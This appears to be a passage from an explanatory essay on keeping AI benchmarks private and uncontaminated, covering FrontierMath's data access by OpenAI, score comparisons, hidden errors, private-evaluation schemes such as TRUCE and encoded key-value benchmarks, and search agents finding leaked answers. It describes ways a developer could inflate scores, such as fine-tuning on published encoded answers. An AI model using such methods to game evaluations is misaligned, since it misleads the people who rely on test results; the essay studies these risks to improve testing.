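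Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to the LessWrong post, calling the secrecy about funding a mistake. He said there was a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train models on the material. OpenAI staff said the company had not trained o3 on the problems or used them to guide the model's development. Epoch's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's score, but said Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model on held-out problems.

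Several people who commented on the post wanted the agreement in writing, and one of the contributors doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI kept to it. Others pointed out that a developer with the answers could, without training on the problems, test many small experimental models and keep whichever techniques score best. Developers do this with popular public benchmarks too, but there their competitors can do the same. Using private problems this way seems a more serious worry than outright cheating, because it wouldn't break the promise as Besiroglu described it.

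Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they start work. It later added Tier 4 and withheld 20 of that tier's 48 private problems from OpenAI, including the questions. On *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, the page for a newer set of unsolved problems, Epoch AI offers the solution-checking programs for a fee and promises not to give any organisation exclusive access.

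### Scores on the shared and held-out problems

If OpenAI's models had benefited from its access, they should do better on the problems it can see than on the others. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives separate scores for GPT-5.2 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* does so for its successor:

| Model and problems | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
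|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems that OpenAI had never received from Epoch. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a P value of about 0.03 for GPT-5.2 Pro and 0.07 for GPT-5.4 Pro. The second result is in line with Epoch's statement that the difference is not significant. Exposure can't explain the gap, because it would have raised scores on the problems OpenAI had received, so the held-out problems are probably easier.

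Epoch reasonably concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro showed no evidence of overfitting, but easier held-out problems could hide a benefit from access to the shared ones. A model from a company without access could serve as a reference, as in test equating. If it scored 15% on the shared problems and 55% on the held-out ones, GPT-5.4 Pro's 25% and 55% would suggest that access raised its score on the shared problems by about 10 points.

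On Tiers 1–3 the gap is in the direction that exposure would produce. The 95% margin on it is

1.96 × √[0.5 × 0.5 × (1/237 + 1/53)] = 0.149,

or about 15 points, so the 10-point gap could be chance or could conceal a larger effect. Also, OpenAI has the questions for these 53 held-out problems and lacks only the solutions, which it could pay mathematicians to work out.

### Errors that outsiders could not see

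A notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported on 11 May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked them, Epoch released a second version on 12 June. It corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, which together make up 42% of the set.

The errors had remained for up to a year and a half after the test was announced. Errors in public benchmarks can also go uncorrected for years, as they did in SWE-bench, but anyone who doubts an answer can look at the question. With FrontierMath, outsiders could examine only a dozen published examples. Epoch discovered two of the errors when it tested GPT-5.2 Pro and found that the model's correct answers had been marked wrong.

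Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models scored higher on the corrected version but ranked in a similar order. As with the faulty problems in GSM8K, Epoch could use the old errors to look for memorisation, by checking whether OpenAI's models gave the incorrect official answers more often than other companies' models.

Tier 4 has since become too easy to separate the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6%, which matches 40 of the 41 private problems, so it failed at most one held-out problem. At least 13 of the 20 held-out problems must remain after the removals, so GPT-6 Astra solved at least 92% of the held-out part unless Epoch has shared more of them. A model can also score highly without access to the problems, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 87.8% without it, compared with 83.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

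A test's makers can also keep the questions secret until the test and publish them soon afterwards. First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems between 2 and 5 October, with 24 hours for each system. Thirty experts graded the anonymised solutions, and on 14 October the organisers published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports and the costs. Anyone can now look for mistakes, but because the problems are public, the organisers need new ones for the next batch. With only ten problems, each is worth 10 percentage points of a system's score.

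### Testing a model without showing the questions

When Epoch tests an OpenAI model, it has to send the problems to OpenAI's servers, even those it otherwise withholds from OpenAI. Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, and the test included the 20 held-out Tier 4 problems. Epoch kept the solutions, but whether the questions stayed secret then depended on how OpenAI handled the conversations. Some companies offer a service that doesn't retain conversations, but the evaluator still has to trust the company not to keep them.

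This kind of leak may be common. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of research papers that tested language models. In 42% of those papers, researchers may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 by using a service whose terms allowed the company to learn from conversations. Altogether, they exposed about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks.

TRUCE is software for running a private benchmark on a private model. It offers five arrangements:

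| Arrangement | Where the test runs | Whom or what people have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Online service | On the developer's servers | The developer, not to train on the questions |
| Open model | On the benchmark owner's computer | The owner, to run the test correctly |
| Third party | On an independent computer | The third party, to protect the model and the questions |
| Confidential hardware | In a sealed part of a computer | The hardware |
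| Secure computation | On both sides' computers together | The cryptography |

With confidential hardware, the developer encrypts the model and the benchmark's owner encrypts the questions. Only a sealed part of the machine can decrypt them, and even the company that hosts the machine can't see inside it. The sealed part runs the test and releases the score.

Secure computation lets the two sides calculate the result jointly without a shared machine, by exchanging numbers that look random. One common technique splits each secret number into two parts. For example, 14 could become 9,203 and −9,189, and someone who has only one part learns nothing about the 14. The computers work on the parts separately and combine them only to get the score. The most efficient systems, including the one in TRUCE, assume that both sides run the agreed program faithfully.

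Rajore and colleagues timed these methods on Llama 2 7B, a small open model, with a test of 5,153 items. Each item took 0.0530 seconds on an ordinary third-party computer and 0.0535 seconds, or 1% more, on confidential hardware. Secure computation took 12.3 seconds per item, so the full test would take almost 18 hours instead of under five minutes. The two sides would also have to exchange 199 terabytes of data.

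These timings are for samples of 100 tokens, but a model may use up to a million on one FrontierMath problem. If time and data grew in proportion, secure computation would take about 34 hours and 386 terabytes per problem, even for this small model. Confidential hardware looks much more practical, if a company agrees to let its encrypted model leave its servers.

TRUCE protects the questions from the developer but doesn't make it easier for outsiders to find errors in them. Rajore and colleagues suggest that an auditor could check a private benchmark's quality. The public would then have to trust the auditor, but at least someone other than the owner would have examined the benchmark.

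### Questions that a model can answer but not learn

In their May 2026 paper, Al-Lawati and colleagues object to private benchmarks for several reasons. A central evaluator can limit how often people test their models, and its fees put open-source developers at a disadvantage. Companies rarely want to hand over their models, but testing through their online services exposes the questions. Outsiders also find it harder to verify the results.

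They also criticise benchmarks that keep adding new problems, because these take a lot of work, soon end up in training data, and make it hard to compare this year's models with last year's. Equating scores across editions can make the comparison easier, but the evaluator still has to keep producing new editions.

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose an alternative, which is to publish a benchmark that a model can take but not train on. When a transformer, the usual kind of language model, processes a question, each layer calculates two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for every token. The model uses the stored keys and values to produce its answer, so it no longer needs most of its other calculations. Al-Lawati and colleagues would publish these keys and values, the last token's state just before the final layer, and the correct answer, but not the question's text.

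Ordinary training can't use a question whose tokens are missing, so a developer shouldn't be able to train on the questions by accident. This may not stop a developer who is determined to cheat, because the correct answers are public. Such a developer could load the published numbers, let the model begin its answer, and adjust the model to make the correct answer more probable. This method seems to need only the numbers and the answer, although Al-Lawati and colleagues argue that fine-tuning needs the whole text.

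The proposal has other difficulties:

- The numbers suit only the model that produced them, so evaluators would have to translate them for every other model, and an inaccurate translation could lower a score.
- Other researchers have reconstructed text from stored keys and values, although this works much less well on many newer models.
- For Llama 2 7B, 100,000 tokens of questions would take up 50 gigabytes, or about 350 megabytes with heavy compression.
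- The method doesn't suit tests in which later questions depend on the model's earlier actions.

The paper's main text does not report testing such a benchmark. It relies on related experiments, such as joining the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another with little loss of performance. It suggests comparing models' scores on the plain and encoded versions of existing benchmarks. Researchers should also deliberately train a model on an encoded benchmark, by ordinary and unusual methods, and see whether its score rises. Even if the method works, people won't be able to read the encoded questions, so errors could stay hidden, as they did in FrontierMath.

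### Answers found during the test

A model with web search can find a published answer during the test, even if the question wasn't in its training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, using six sets of medical questions. They mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that repeatedly searches the web and reads pages before answering. Another AI model judged whether any page the agent had read contained both the question and the answer.

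| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found online | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU (medical part) | 544 | 8% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 3% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (medical part) | 149 | 2% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 1% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

The agent found answers to about 9% of the questions, most of them from MedMCQA, an older and widely copied benchmark. The true share may be a little higher, because the judge missed about a sixth of the cases that people identified on Medbullets. Other agents may also be better at finding answers. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions.

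Most of the gain from search seems legitimate. On MedXpertQA, the score rose by 12 points although the agent found the answers to only 1% of the questions. On MedMCQA, it got about 97.5% right after finding the answer, compared with 84.4% on questions where its searches had turned up only links associated with benchmarks or exam material. If it would otherwise have got 84.4% of the leaked questions right too, the leaks added

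0.243 × (97.5 − 84.4) = 3.2 points,

out of a total gain of about 15.

Wang and colleagues report that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The 4% appears to be the difference between the overall score of 24.8% and the score of 20.8% on questions where no such link appeared. But the agent found answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 points. The two groups of questions may also differ in difficulty. On MedQA, the agent did worse when such links appeared, perhaps because it searched more on harder questions and so had more chances to encounter them.

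Switching off search altogether also removes legitimate help, so it can't isolate the effect of leaked answers. A better experiment would run the same agent on the same questions twice, once with the leaking pages blocked. Wang and colleagues recommend running tests in sealed environments without access to those pages, and recording every search so that others can check what the agent read.

Epoch lets models search the web during FrontierMath because the problems are private and mathematicians also look things up. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author hadn't known about, which let it skip much of the intended work. Finding the preprint was legitimate research, but the problem was easier than its author had thought.

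Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) introduces a test that doesn't depend on hiding the questions. The test has 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had answered by August. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. A model can't recall or look up the solution to an unsolved question, but that protection ends for each question once someone publishes a proof.
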